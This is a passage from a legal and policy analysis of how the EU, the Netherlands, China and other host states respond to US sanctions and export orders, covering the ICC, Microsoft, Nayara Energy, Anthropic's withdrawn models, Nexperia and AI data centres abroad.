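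In May 2026 the prime ministers of Spain and Slovenia, Pedro Sánchez and Robert Golob, joined the call. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had consulted member states on "concrete and feasible solutions", but would not say whether the statute was one of them (Dell'Omodarme, 2026, *Spain and Slovenia are calling on the EU to block US sanctions*).

The Commission's position became only slightly clearer after the US sanctioned the ICC itself. The EU said it "deeply regrets" the decision but welcomed Washington's readiness to discuss its concerns (The Brussels Times, *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system*, 2026). The ICC's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, complained that a "lack of clarity" from Brussels was leaving companies and charities uncertain (Faggionato, *A top ICC official urges the European Commission to act*, 2026). On 9 November the EU's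 foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort and said the EU had just under six months to find alternatives (EconoTimes, *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating*, 2026).

On 25 November Parliament called on the Commission to update the statute and use it. In its report, Parliament blamed the sanctions for a "climate of concern" among European banks, insurers and digital providers, which had led some to cut more ties than the sanctions required, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to shield global justice system from rising foreign pressure* (2026). Votemap's *The EU's Strategy for the Protection of International Justice* lists the vote as 438 to 168, with 38 abstentions.

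McGrath, the justice commissioner, declined to commit himself on 4 December and pointed to a recent notice about European companies continuing to serve the ICC, according to Anadolu Ajansı. He said the Commission was ready to take any measure needed to protect the ICC's work, but that diplomacy still had a chance.

The effect of a listing is uncertain. Duval (2026), in *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*, argues that a listing could work better than it did for Iran, because companies that supply the ICC with catering or electricity have far less to lose in America than banks had. Sexton doubts it would help with banks, since most would rather pay a European fine than lose access to the American financial system.

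Both may be right, because they have different suppliers in mind. A Dutch caterer could keep working and point to the statute if an American customer complained. The statute would help least with software from an American group. It would bind Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, but the American parent could still withdraw the service, leaving the subsidiary with nothing to supply even if it wanted to obey European law. The ICC might then try to recover its losses from Microsoft's assets in Europe, but it is unclear whether it could, because the statute protects people and companies engaged in international trade, and an international criminal court does not obviously qualify.

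In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the Commission to act before the American licence expires. A listing now would also tell suppliers what European law requires while they are still deciding whether to leave. If the Commission waited until April, many would already have left.

### Microsoft's promises to European governments

On 30 April 2025, two weeks before the report about Khan's email, Brad Smith published *Microsoft announces new European digital commitments*. He promised that Microsoft would "promptly and vigorously" contest any government's order to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. Microsoft would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the Commission. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data centres. Microsoft would also keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland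 and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend services.

The promise to sue is useful against an informal request or an order with a weak legal basis. A company that has promised its customers that it will sue cannot comply as quietly as the American parent companies that kept their Canadian subsidiaries out of China in the 1950s. Microsoft had also sued the US government several times before.

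But Microsoft promised only to contest an order, and would normally have to comply while the case continued, as Dresser found in 1982. A court might be more suspicious of a ban on cloud services for a whole continent, especially if the president gave poor reasons. Even a few weeks without email and files, though, would seriously harm a government.

The copies of the code in Switzerland address that danger more directly, since no American official could remove them. The Commerce Department could still use its re-export rules to forbid the European partners to run the code, and a partner that disobeyed would risk a denial order. A partner would also need servers, customers' data and engineers who knew the system, and would have to fix new security flaws without Microsoft's help. Nobody has publicly shown that a partner could keep the service running under these conditions.

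European governments might tell the partners to go ahead anyway if Washington cut off a whole country. That would resemble the pipeline dispute, with the finished goods already on European soil. The arrangement seems much less useful if Washington sanctions one customer. Smith's promise concerned orders to suspend cloud operations in Europe, and the contract clause covers national governments and the Commission. The ICC is neither, and the sanctions against it do not affect the rest of Microsoft's European business.

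### Article 32 of the Data Act

Since 12 September 2025, Article 32 of the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to stop foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU, if access would conflict with EU or national law. Non-personal data might include a factory's machine readings or a ministry's building plans. The EU's data protection law covers personal data separately.

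A provider can follow a foreign court's or agency's demand if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. Without an agreement, if handing over the data would risk breaking European law, the provider may do so only when:

- the foreign legal system requires the demand to give reasons, to be proportionate and to be specific, for instance by showing a link to a particular suspect;
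- a court in that country can review the provider's objections;
- that court can take account of the interests that European law protects.

The provider may then hand over only the minimum amount of data. It must tell the customer beforehand, unless a criminal investigation requires secrecy.

These rules have the same weakness as the blocking statute when the provider is American. A US court can order the parent company to produce data it controls in a European data centre, and punish it for refusing. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal affairs director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. Technical measures protect the data better than legal ones, because the provider can't hand over readable data if only the customer holds the encryption key.

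Article 32 covers foreign governments' attempts to obtain data, not orders to stop a service. In the ICC's case, Washington wanted to deny one customer the use of its own accounts. A provider that locked the ICC out but kept all its files in Dublin would give Washington no data, and so would not breach the article.

Other parts of the Data Act, which help customers leave a provider, may be more useful. A contract can require at most two months' notice, the move should normally take no more than 30 days, and the customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. These rights depend on the provider still being allowed to deal with the customer, so they would help the ICC during the American licence period but much less after an immediate cut-off.

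### Nayara Energy sues in Delhi

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off an entire company in India, the oil refiner Nayara Energy. The EU had sanctioned Nayara, which is part-owned by the Russian company Rosneft, on 18 July. According to S&P Global, Nayara's refinery at Vadinar can process 400,000 barrels a day, and the company has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and 7 per cent of its fuel stations.

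Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within days. Nayara's employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to the Indian internet firm Rediff for a temporary replacement, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara complained that it could not access its own data although it had fully paid for its licences (PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025)).

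Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an urgent order to restore the services. It said that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, which rested only on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the European sanctions. By 30 July, Nayara's lawyer had told the judges that Microsoft had restored everything. According to Rediff (2025), the judges directed Microsoft to deal with any further concerns and closed the case. Microsoft said it was still talking to the EU.

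The WorldECR headline *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) overstates the facts in the article. Nayara, the refiner, said the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, but the judges did not need to decide whether Microsoft could lawfully suspend an Indian customer because of European law. Like BAWAG in Austria, Microsoft gave way before anyone penalised it.

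Nayara's lawsuit probably influenced Microsoft, though Microsoft may also have concluded that the EU sanctions did not require the suspension. EU sanctions bind European companies and business done in the EU, but generally not an American company's operations in India, so Microsoft could look for a way to serve Nayara from outside Europe. The United States had not ordered the suspension, so restoring the service carried no obvious risk of punishment there, while an Indian judge could threaten Microsoft's business in a very large market.

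An American order would have changed that calculation. Microsoft's executives would have faced prosecution at home for obeying the Delhi court, and the engineers who could reopen the accounts might have been within reach of American prosecutors. The court could have fined the Indian subsidiary or awarded damages to Nayara, but neither would have restored the email accounts. The Nayara case shows that a local lawsuit can work quickly when no order at home prevents the provider from restoring service.

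Even so, it did not protect the refinery from the sanctions as a whole. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that shipowners wanted to end their contracts with Nayara, which had to cut production because it could not store enough fuel. An Indian court had much less power over foreign shipowners than over a software company with offices and customers in India.

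### Washington withdraws two AI models

The US government went further in June 2026, when it made an AI company shut off a product for foreigners everywhere. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, had released its model Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable was a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5, which only a few customers could use because of fears about cyberattacks. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models.

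Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reported that the directive covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the models for all its customers, including Americans, and it took the models offline the same day.

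The government gave its reasons mostly through the press. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official then accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the directive had not specified any security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a "transparent, fair, clear" legal process (AP, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*).

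The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic began to restore access the next day, according to *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026).

Foreign customers lost the two models for nearly three weeks. The damage was probably small, because most of them had had access to Fable for only three days and few can have depended on it yet. The directive did not cover Anthropic's older models. A year later, the same order could have stopped software that companies or ministries had built around Fable, and the only quick replacement from Anthropic would have been a weaker model.

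There is no public record of a host government responding with a counter-order, a blocking measure or a lawsuit. The shutdown may have been too short for any of them to act. In 1982 France had nine weeks between the new American rules and the first shipment from Le Havre, and used them to prepare a requisition. Anthropic had obeyed before most foreign officials could have read the directive. The shutdown also affected American customers, so foreign governments could not easily say that Washington had singled out their companies.

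Host states had few tools in any case. The annex to the EU blocking statute does not list the American export control laws, so the statute did not forbid Anthropic's European subsidiaries to comply with the order. A court in Paris or Tokyo could have ordered a local subsidiary to honour its contracts, but only the parent company could switch the models back on. Some copies may have been running in data centres outside the United States, where the host state would have had jurisdiction over the machines, but Anthropic still controlled the software and the customers' access. Anthropic restored the models once the Commerce Department had finished its own review, and nothing public suggests that a foreign objection played a part.

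## Nexperia and China's counter-orders, 2025–2026

Nexperia is a Dutch company owned by Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, so it is included here as a comparison rather than as another American subsidiary. Two host states intervened in the company. The Netherlands took control of it away from Wingtech. China then banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and the managers of those plants stopped obeying the Dutch headquarters. Because Nexperia makes physical goods in Europe and Asia, governments could reach far more of its business than they can of a cloud service's.

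Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and grew out of the semiconductor division of Philips. Wingtech paid more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) for it between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia ships more than 110 billion parts a year, many of them simple ones such as transistors and diodes. Car makers need them in large numbers, and a missing transistor can hold up a car's production.

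### American pressure and the Dutch order

In December 2024 the US Commerce Department put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American goods and technology to the companies on it. Nexperia was not listed, but in June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch government that the company might lose access to the American market if Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, stayed on as its chief executive. *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (Dutch News, 2025) describes the court papers that revealed the warning.

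On 30 September 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. The rule covered Nexperia because Wingtech, a listed company, owned all of it. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch Government Uses Rare Emergency Powers to Intervene in Chinese-Owned Nexperia* (2025) points out that the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia the same day.

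The Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, which lets ministers give orders to keep essential goods available in an emergency. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), no minister had used the act since it came into force in 1952. The order barred Nexperia for one year from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel. It applied to 30 Nexperia subsidiaries, branches and offices worldwide, including those in China.

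The minister could also block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's supply of chips, while ordinary production continued. This was meant to keep factories and knowledge where they were. It was milder than the French requisition of 1982 because it did not require Nexperia to deliver anything.

The Dutch government said it acted because "serious governance shortcomings" threatened to take important technology out of Europe, a concern it could have had without any American rule. The American warning did give it a reason to want Zhang gone, but the Dutch order did not free Nexperia from the American rule, since Wingtech still owned all the shares. The dates alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the Dutch were acting for Washington.

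### The court suspends the chief executive

Nexperia's other directors had meanwhile gone to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run. The judges took their first measures on 1 October in a closed hearing. Wingtech later complained that they had acted without hearing its side.

After an emergency hearing, the court ruled on 7 October that there were valid reasons to doubt that Zhang was managing the company properly. It suspended him as a director and placed almost all the voting rights on Wingtech's shares under independent administration. It also appointed Guido Dierick as a temporary director, and the finance chief, Stefan Tilger, became acting chief executive, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention* (2025).

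Like the French administrator of 1965, the new management owed its position to insiders who had asked a court to protect the company from its majority owner. The Dutch judges went further by taking away the votes attached to Wingtech's shares, so that Wingtech still owned the shares but could not use them to appoint someone else.

In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation into Nexperia's management. Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe* reports the court's concerns that the company had not handled a conflict of interest carefully enough and had broken agreements with the economic affairs ministry. The court also saw signs that Nexperia had changed its strategy without internal consultation as sanctions approached. Its other concerns were that the company had restricted the authority of its European managers and announced their dismissal.

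### China's export ban and the break with headquarters

Soon after the Dutch order, the Chinese government restricted exports from all Nexperia sites in China. Car makers around the world scrambled for supplies and substitutes, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. The Dutch government had used an emergency law to keep chips available, but its intervention helped cause a shortage.

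That October the Chinese unit also told its staff to disregard instructions from the Dutch headquarters. In a statement the following May, Nexperia (2026) accused the unit's managers of ignoring lawful instructions, refusing to pay other companies in the group, taking corporate seals and opening unauthorised bank accounts. A Chinese company normally uses its official seal to sign contracts and deal with banks, so whoever holds the seal can run much of the company's business, regardless of what the shareholders in Nijmegen decide.

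The supply of wafers, the silicon discs on which Nexperia makes its chips, also broke down. China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) describes a cut-off by the Dutch side. Nexperia says its Chinese unit would not accept wafers on normal commercial terms. Both accounts may be partly true, since a headquarters has little reason to keep supplying a plant that has stopped paying it.

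In Dongguan, the southern Chinese city with Nexperia's largest assembly plant, China was the host state and the Dutch headquarters was the foreign parent. The Dutch order covered sites in China, so it was itself extraterritorial. The Netherlands had a strong legal claim over the company in Nijmegen, but it could not install a new manager in Dongguan if the staff and local authorities would not accept one.

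### What the governments could trade

China lifted its export ban after President Trump met President Xi in late October. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order, calling the suspension a constructive step after talks with Beijing. Nexperia still had to tell the minister about any transfer of production resources or knowledge between its sites, according to *Government intervention*, an account of the case by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

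China had won a concession from the Dutch government in about seven weeks, but Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. The minister could suspend the government's order but not the court's measures, so Zhang stayed suspended. Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court on 26 November.

The court measures made a diplomatic settlement harder. In 1982 Reagan could end the pipeline sanctions by announcing it on the radio, because his own government had imposed them. When courts have taken over a company's management, their government has less to offer in negotiations, even if it wants a deal.

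### Who controlled which half of production

Nexperia makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester. Its assembly plants in China (Dongguan and Wuxi), Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, put them in protective packages and test them.

Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments came from its Dongguan plant, the head of its Chinese unit says in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Both of the group's own wafer plants were in Europe. The Chinese and European shares of production overlap, because the same transistor could start in Hamburg and ship from Dongguan.

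| | Dutch headquarters | Chinese unit |
|---|---|---|
| Held after the split | The legal seat, both European wafer plants, and assembly in Malaysia and the Philippines | Assembly and testing in Dongguan and Wuxi |
| Lacked | The plant behind about 70 per cent of shipments | Wafers from Nexperia's plants in Europe |

Taking over the headquarters therefore did not give the Dutch court a working company. The court could order the managers in Hamburg to make wafers, but car makers cannot use wafers until they are made into finished chips. The Chinese unit could keep its assembly lines and staff but still needed a supply of wafers. John Brown had been in a similar position during the pipeline dispute, when it had 15 turbines without General Electric's rotors.

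Unlike the turbine makers, both halves of Nexperia found ways to replace much of what they had lost. The Chinese unit turned to Chinese manufacturers and in July and August 2026 began early production on 12-inch wafers, which each yield more than twice as many chips as an 8-inch wafer. In September the unit's chief expected to make its three main product lines entirely in China by the end of the year. The chief had an interest in appearing independent of the Dutch, but the unit had already launched products using the new wafers. The Dutch headquarters added capacity in Malaysia, in the Philippines and at outside manufacturers.

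Nexperia's chips were easier to replace because they were simple. Many companies can make a standard transistor, though car makers have to check that a replacement is reliable. More advanced chips would probably have taken much longer.

### The cost to both sides

Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts, effective 1 October 2025. A group normally includes every company it controls in its accounts, so Nexperia was acknowledging that it no longer controlled these five, though it still owned shares in them. Most of the $1.18 billion in one-off losses came from asset write-downs and the removal of the subsidiaries.

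Revenue for 2025 fell by only about 1 per cent, to $2.04 billion, but this understates the damage because the company had operated normally for nine months of that year.

Wingtech lost more, with revenue falling by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, to 2.1 billion yuan, and its shares losing over 70 per cent of their value between January and mid-November. It still formally owned Nexperia and had influence over the Chinese plants, but it no longer directed the group whose sales had supported its business.

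### Rival lawsuits in Dongguan and Amsterdam

Wingtech sought up to $8 billion through international arbitration in January 2026. In May a court in Dongguan accepted its lawsuit seeking a further 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) lists the defendants as three Dutch companies in the Nexperia group and three executives, including Tilger. Wingtech argued that the Dutch order and the Amsterdam court's measures were discriminatory, and that China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law entitled it to compensation.

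In August the Dongguan court froze assets worth 2.1 billion yuan, including Nexperia's stakes in the five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia replied that the freeze did not affect its daily business, because it had not controlled those companies since October 2025. But if Wingtech wins, it might collect its damages from these assets.

Nexperia then sued Wingtech, the Chinese unit and Zhang in the Netherlands. It currently estimates its losses at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). A Dutch court also granted Nexperia an injunction to protect its intellectual property in the EU.

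On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese unit not to interfere with Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), which draws on Wingtech's stock exchange filings, sets out the details:

- Wingtech had seven days to withdraw two claims in Dongguan. One asked for an end to the Dutch investigation, and the other for all of Nexperia's shares, free of charge, if the investigation went on.
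- It could not use a Dongguan ruling of 2 November to stop Nexperia from selling assets or to block a long-term solution.
- It had to let the court's officials approach possible investors.
- Most breaches carried a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total.

Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. Chinese courts probably would not collect the fines, but Wingtech's most valuable foreign asset, its stake in a Dutch company, is within the Amsterdam court's reach. The Dongguan court has similar power over Nexperia's Chinese assets, so each court can punish the other side, though neither can reunite the company.

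The dispute may end in a formal split. Wingtech says the court's officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outside investors took a controlling stake in the rest. The officials deny seeking to divide Nexperia, though they are looking for investors to take either a majority or a minority stake. They warn that export controls in several countries would create "serious risks" if Wingtech regained control. Reducing Wingtech's stake below 50 per cent would at least address an American rule based on ownership, which suspending the chief executive did not.

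### China's two laws of 2021

China adopted the first of its two main tools in January 2021, when the commerce ministry issued its blocking rules. They follow the European model, except that the ministry decides case by case which foreign measures to block. Anyone who disobeys a blocking order risks a warning, an instruction to correct the violation or a fine. A Chinese company that suffers a loss can also sue.

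The rules deal mainly with foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. American sanctions on a Chinese refinery for buying Iranian oil are a clear example. A US ban on selling American chips to China is less obviously covered, because it concerns direct trade between the United States and China.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021 and has a higher legal status because China's legislature passed it. It lets the government refuse visas, freeze assets and put foreign companies or individuals on a sanctions list. Article 12 also lets Chinese companies and citizens sue anyone who harms them by carrying out discriminatory foreign measures. Wingtech is relying on this law in Dongguan.

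Chinese courts have begun to apply Article 12 in ordinary commercial disputes. Stephenson Harwood's *Sanctions, export controls and other trade restrictions* (2026) describes a shipping company that refused to perform a contract, citing foreign sanctions. The court held that this amounted to implementing the sanctions, and that Article 12 could apply even if the parties had chosen Singapore law. A company therefore cannot count on a sanctions clause to protect it in China.

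Wingtech's claim is harder to bring under the law than the shipping case, because the shipping company had refused to serve a Chinese customer, while Nexperia's managers had asked a Dutch court to examine how a Dutch company was run. Wingtech has a better argument about the minister's order, which covered sites in China, but the government suspended that order in November 2025. Much of the claim therefore depends on treating a court's decision about company management as a kind of sanction.

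### The regulations of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, China added rules for applying its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), they allow bans on data transfers and on leaving the country, as well as seizure of intellectual property.

Two further sets of regulations came in April 2026. Decree 834, which protects supply chains, allows the government to investigate a foreign company that stops dealing with Chinese companies "in violation of normal market principles", as CTILS's *China Continues to Develop its Anti-sanctions Toolkit and Put Them into Action* (2026) puts it. The article, by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, says that moving a supply chain out of China or withholding key components for non-commercial reasons might count. On that reading, Nexperia's halted wafer shipments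 and new capacity in Malaysia could both prompt an investigation, although none is publicly known.

Decree 835 covers foreign governments' claims to authority over conduct outside their territory. The justice ministry can declare such a claim unlawful, after which nobody may carry it out or help to do so. It can also issue a prohibition order to a particular company, the kind of specific command that the defendants in *Brodie* lacked. A company that disobeys may face fines and limits on its trade, data transfers and staff travel. Foreign companies that help to carry out an unlawful measure can be placed on a "malicious entity list", and the penalties can extend to other companies in the same group.

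### The orders issued so far

The Chinese government has publicly used these powers three times to forbid compliance with foreign measures:

| Date in 2026 | Authority and rules | Foreign measure | What China prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May | Commerce ministry, blocking rules of 2021 | US sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil | Recognising, enforcing or complying with the sanctions |
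| 15 May | Justice ministry, Decree 835 | EU demands for information in a subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners | Carrying out the demands or helping to do so |
| 19 August | Justice ministry, Decree 835 | Similar EU demands in an investigation of the online retailer JD.com | Carrying out the demands or helping to do so |

Beijing has separately sanctioned individual foreign companies and people, but those sanctions punish their targets and do not require businesses in China to ignore particular foreign rules. The ban on Nexperia's exports was an export control.

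The May order on oil came eight days after Washington sanctioned one of the five companies, Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian. It was the first order under rules more than five years old. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that the order also binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreign nationals in China. An American company's subsidiary in Shanghai that refused to buy from Hengli because of the US sanctions would therefore be breaking Chinese law.

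Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons describe the offence as refusing business "solely" to comply with the sanctions, so a company could still refuse for a commercial reason, as it could under the Canadian and European laws. But a ministry that already regulates the company in many other ways may be able to make it reconsider without proving the company's motive in court.

Lawyers disagree about how to classify the two justice ministry announcements. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* treats the Nuctech announcement as a prohibition order. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* calls it a finding that the EU's demands were unlawful, and says that China had not yet issued a prohibition order to a particular company or put anyone on the malicious entity list. CMS's description fits the decree better because both announcements applied to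 everyone. They also left the EU free to continue its investigations, though with less information from China.

No later order is publicly known. When the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies over Cuba on 5 November, Beijing protested and reserved the right to respond (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026)), but it announced no blocking order. On 30 November three US government bodies warned American businesses about the new Chinese laws. China's commerce ministry answered that the measures were defensive and that companies obeying Chinese law had "nothing to worry about" (Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026)). This assurance does little to help a subsidiary whose American parent must also obey US law.

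## AI data centres abroad: which orders could be enforced there

Each half of Nexperia lacked something the other half held. An AI data centre can be divided in the same way on a single site, if a Gulf company owns the buildings and power supply while an American firm holds the passwords to the computers. Whether Washington or the host state could enforce an order there depends on who holds which part.

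### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to identify the operators of 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries, checked the answers by hand, and used ordinary searches and industry databases where the tool found nothing clear. The projects, some only planned, had a reported value of $360 billion. Few owners publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

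| Nationality of operator | All projects | Value of all projects | AI projects | Value of AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other host states' own companies | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these made up nearly half of the total value because they tended to be the largest. The main weakness in these figures is the last row, where the operators are unknown. The American share by value could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if none of those operators was American, to 84 per cent, if all of them were.

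The word "operator" also covers very different businesses. The researchers' list of American operators includes Amazon and Microsoft, which run the computers and their customers' accounts, and Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to companies that bring their own machines. Washington could tell Equinix to switch off a customer, but Equinix would not usually know what that customer's chips were computing.

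Richardson and colleagues call an operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for authority over something otherwise out of reach. For example, the US government can give an order to Amazon in the United States, which Amazon then carries out in its data centres abroad. Operators could also keep records of who uses the chips, or check whether an AI company is keeping its promises. Export controls work mainly by stopping a sale, whereas an order to the operator can affect chips that have been running abroad for years.

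The researchers estimated how far this reaches by starting from another firm's estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. They added 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, which gave about 76 per cent, or up to 80 per cent for AI. The total is only a rough guide because it combines existing capacity with investment that was partly still planned. The researchers also expected that Washington would have to negotiate its claims with the host states.

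The host state also has jurisdiction, because the data centre stands on its territory. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, warns that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or "alter operations". It adds that even close allies' laws do not always match American interests. The paper is the first in a longer research project and leaves a country-by-country survey of these powers for later.

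### Owners and operators in the Gulf and in Paris

The data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, so the count misses the big Gulf deals announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) compares three of these deals with an earlier agreement between Microsoft and G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Humain, the Saudi company in two of the deals, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and is chaired by the crown prince.

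| Site | Owner of the buildings | Who runs the computers | Owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud in G42 data centres, UAE | G42 | Microsoft | Not public |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Not public, though G42 is paying for the campus |
| Amazon–Humain "AI Zone", Saudi Arabia | Not public | Amazon | Amazon, which is using its own servers |
| Humain's "AI factories" with Nvidia chips, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | Humain |

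Accounts of Stargate UAE use "operate" in two senses. The partners' joint announcement, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), says that G42 will build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Chavez describes the UAE as operating the facilities and the American firms as running the core AI systems. Both are probably right, with G42's staff looking after the buildings, electricity and cooling, and the Americans controlling what the chips do.

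The first 200 of Stargate UAE's planned 1,000 megawatts were due to start up in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The wider campus was to reach 5,000 megawatts on one site. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and the Emirati authorities now seem likely to spread the later phases across the country. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the state could instruct the company without invoking any emergency law.

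OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the company developed the deal "in close coordination with the U.S. government", but Chavez found no formal security agreement for the site like the one between Microsoft and G42. The Microsoft-G42 agreement includes a joint compliance committee and lets Microsoft seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts.

American control over the chips has since loosened. A preliminary deal in 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies there, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. Washington expected to attach conditions through export licences. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries.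 G42 and the Emirati operations of American firms such as Amazon and xAI no longer need licences for these chips (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Removing the licences also removed the earlier security conditions (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*).

G42 and its subsidiary Core42 risk losing this access if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 10 April 2027, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Washington could then claim jurisdiction, based on nationality, over the owner of the buildings as well as the firms running the computers. That would strengthen its legal position, but American nationality did not stop Aramco from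 obeying King Faisal in 1973.

American operators are also common in Europe, where they often work through local subsidiaries. However, Leber and colleagues report that a data centre planned near Paris has the French AI company Mistral as its anchor, and that MGX, an AI investor from Abu Dhabi, recently increased its commitment to the project. If Mistral runs the computers, the US government will have no American operator to instruct and will have to rely on its control over the supply of chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they knew the chip type.

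### What host governments could order

Governments compete for data centres by offering tax breaks, land and electricity. Once a company has built a data centre, it cannot move the site, which depends on a particular power line and water supply. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's note for investors, concludes that the host state then has more practical leverage than it had when it was trying to attract the project.

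France has the most direct legal power. The requisition rules it used against Dresser France in 1982 are now in its Defence Code, and parliament rewrote them in 2023. The Council of Ministers can now requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to meet a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, among other grounds. In an urgent matter of national defence, a simpler decree is enough. These powers would cover a data centre and its staff, whoever owns the shares.

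A stopped training run is harder to present as a threat of that kind. If French hospitals were using an AI model and Washington cut it off, the French government would have a good case. Stopping work on next year's model would harm nobody in France straight away, so the government would have to argue that the country's defence or economy depended on finishing it. Opposition politicians could dispute that, as they disputed the requisition of 1982.

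Britain has several narrower powers:

- Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that requisition property. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, and the regulations lapse after 30 days at most unless ministers make new ones.
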